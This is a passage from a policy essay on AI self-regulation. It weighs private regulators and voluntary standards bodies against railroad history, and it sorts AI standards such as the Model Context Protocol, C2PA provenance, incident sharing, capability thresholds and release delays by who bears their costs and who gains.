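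The same thing could easily happen with AI, and the Constitution makes it more likely. A private body that could keep a model off the market would be using something close to government power, and courts generally allow this only if public officials have the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Each added review makes a private regulator more accountable but reduces its speed, which was one of the main reasons for having one.

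Cato proposes that separate private bodies test models for cyber risks, biological risks and so on, each under the federal agency that already deals with that subject. The government would either make decisions to block a model or punish a company, or review them before they took effect. Cato concedes that developers might shop around for the most lenient body, and proposes a federal minimum standard that every body would have to meet.

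This seems more workable than a single FINRA for AI, although an agency would still need people who understood the tests well enough to notice bad ones. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion piece in favor of the idea, suggests a five-year trial for any mandatory scheme. An expiry date would help with regulatory capture, because the largest developers could not count on keeping a regulator that suited them. However, they could also wait for a strict regulator's term to run out.

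### Leaving it to standards bodies

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) prefer standards that companies, academics and public-interest groups write together and that companies adopt voluntarily. They call this approach "second-best" and claim it would work better than the regulation governments can realistically produce, though not as well as an ideal regulator.

Advocates of self-regulation have some good examples. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. When Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew tired of long debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, he and others set up a new standards body. By contrast, the U.S. government promoted an encryption chip in the 1990s that would have let law enforcement read people's messages. The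 government abandoned the chip after a researcher found serious flaws in it and few people adopted it.

Governments can avoid picking a design by setting a target, such as a limit on emissions, and letting companies decide how to meet it. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this would work for AI, whose risks are hard to reduce to a number. They may be right, but if nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is, a private committee of engineers cannot write a precise limit either. The committee could probably revise a bad limit sooner than Congress could.

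Mueller and Yoo recognize the problem with incentives. They write that companies have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products compatible, but that other standards, such as those for reducing bias, may bring a company costs and no immediate benefit. To encourage companies to adopt the second kind, Mueller and Yoo rely partly on the threat of regulation, citing Maxwell and colleagues, and partly on existing law, because a company that follows a respected standard has better evidence that it acted reasonably if someone sues it.

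The threat of regulation is hard to reconcile with Gavoor's argument, because if good voluntary rules make legislation less likely, they also weaken the threat that made companies follow them. Lawsuits put steadier pressure on companies, but a court can award damages only after someone has been hurt, and a developer could not pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

Mueller and Yoo respond to the worry about lenient standards by arguing that a company would face a public backlash if it chose a weak industry standard over a strict one with wider support. That may be true, but Meta refused to sign the European code of practice in 2025 and still had a place at the White House signing a year later.

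They argue more convincingly that public regulators suffer from capture too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They also think chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and app makers want different things, so no single group will dominate a standards body. That is plausible for technical formats but less reassuring for rules that would slow AI down, because chipmakers and cloud companies also earn more when developers train bigger models sooner.

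### Sorting AI standards by incentive

"AI standards" covers rules with very different incentives, so the railroads' experience is a better guide to some than to others.

| Standard | Who pays? | Who benefits? | Does ignoring it pay? | Can outsiders check? | Closest railroad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Developers and toolmakers, a little | The same companies and their users | Rarely | Yes | Time zones |
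| C2PA | Camera makers, AI developers and platforms | Mostly viewers and publishers | Often | Yes, file by file | Mostly couplers |
| Sharing incident reports | The company that had the incident | Other developers and the public | Yes, if nobody finds out | Seldom | Neither |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | The developer | Mostly the public | Yes | In part | Couplers |
| Delaying a release | The developer that waits | The public and the developer's competitors | Yes, a lot | Seldom | Neither |

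### Connecting models to tools

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a common standard, each model might need its own connector for each tool, so five models and a thousand tools could need 5,000 connectors. If they all use the protocol, each model and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 1,005.

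Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024. OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors, announced support within about six months, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation it had set up with other companies. No law required any of this. A toolmaker that insisted on its own system would mostly lose users, and anyone could see that its tool did not connect.

This is very much like standard time, but the comparison doesn't extend to the protocol's safety advice. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse when a model tries to use a tool. A product without this safeguard still connects, and may be more convenient. The protocol's rapid spread is therefore good evidence that companies want compatible tools, but very little evidence that they follow the safety advice.

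### Marking where media came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or AI program attaches a signed record to the file, and editing software can add to it. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a file without one could be genuine or fake.

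Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the C2PA coalition in 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined later, and several companies now sell cameras that attach C2PA records. But in October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and only in the description.

One difficulty is that a picture's record has to survive every step. Suppose a picture passes through a camera, an editing program, a news site and a social media platform, and each keeps the record 80 percent of the time. Only about 41 percent of such pictures would arrive with the record intact. Railroads had a similar problem when only some of their cars had automatic couplers.

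The platforms also have little reason to fix this, because viewers fooled by a fake video don't usually blame the platform enough to leave. The format is a coordination standard, since everyone gains from using the same one, but carrying and displaying the records costs the platforms money and mainly helps other people.

Lawmakers have started to intervene. Since August 2026, California has required makers of generative AI systems to put hidden information about origin in the images, video and audio those systems produce. From January 2027, it will also require large platforms to show users this kind of information. The law refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body without naming C2PA, much as the 1893 act required automatic couplers without specifying a design.

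### Sharing incidents

Developers could learn from one another's accidents, but the company that reports one may suffer for it. Suppose six developers each have an incident. Reporting it does 2 units of harm to the company, through embarrassment and legal risk, and brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the other five. If all six report, each has a net gain of 5 − 2 = 3. A company that keeps quiet while the others report gains 5.

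The group could share reports only with members that contribute. A company excluded for not reporting would then get 0, so it would do better to report. But the others cannot exclude a company for hiding an incident they don't know about. Neither railroad case fits this problem well, because everyone could see a station clock and an inspector could examine a coupler.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members have shared. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since disclosed incidents publicly, but some of these involved other people's computers, and such incidents are harder to hide.

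Mueller and Yoo suggest a common format for reporting flaws to a model's developer and to other companies that use the model. This would help a little by making reports easier to write and compare, but a company that feared a lawsuit would still hesitate to report a flaw. Protection for whistleblowers and penalties for concealment would probably help more.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A threshold specifies how capable a model can become before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. The developer pays for the tests and safeguards, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise suffer an attack or accident. Railroads had the same problem with couplers, and AI developers have made less progress on it than the railroads had by 1887. The railroads had one recommended design by then, whereas each AI developer still sets its own thresholds and can change them.

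Agreeing on common tests for AI models is the part of self-regulation that resembles agreeing on time zones. Common tests would make it easier for developers, customers and governments to compare models, and developers lose little by measuring a danger in the same way. But agreeing on a test does not settle what score is too dangerous, or make anyone act on the result. Although Cato prefers competing private bodies, it would have a single federal center define the thresholds that decide which models fall under the strictest rules.

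Safety frameworks have become common, but their adoption means less than it appears to because each company still controls its own limits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and said that outside testing should be mandatory and unsafe models should be kept off the market. He was asking for something like the 1893 act, and his company had already adopted some of the safeguards such a law would require.

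### Delaying a release

A promise to delay a dangerous model is even harder to keep, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not. A railroad that fitted safer couplers had to pay for them, but it did not lose passengers to railroads without them.

Suppose two developers would each earn 10 a month from a new model. If both wait a month for more safety tests, each loses 10. If only one waits, it loses 30, because it also loses customers worth 20 to the competitor that goes ahead.

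Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company has kept such a promise. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model it planned to let anyone download, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it the next month. That may well have been the reason, but a company can also delay a model because it isn't good enough yet. It is just as hard to catch a developer that skips a promised delay, since only its own staff know when the tests should have stopped the release. Anthropic's promise to pause, the most prominent of this kind, became conditional in 2026.

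The closest comparison from the 1880s is the railroads' agreements about money, which kept breaking down for the same reason. In 1887 Congress banned railroads from pooling their traffic and revenue.

Antitrust law could cause similar trouble for AI developers, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Gavoor calls antitrust the central legal limit on self-regulation. A court is unlikely to object much to an agreement to use the same protocol, but developers that wanted to slow down together would probably need the government's permission and someone to check that they all did.
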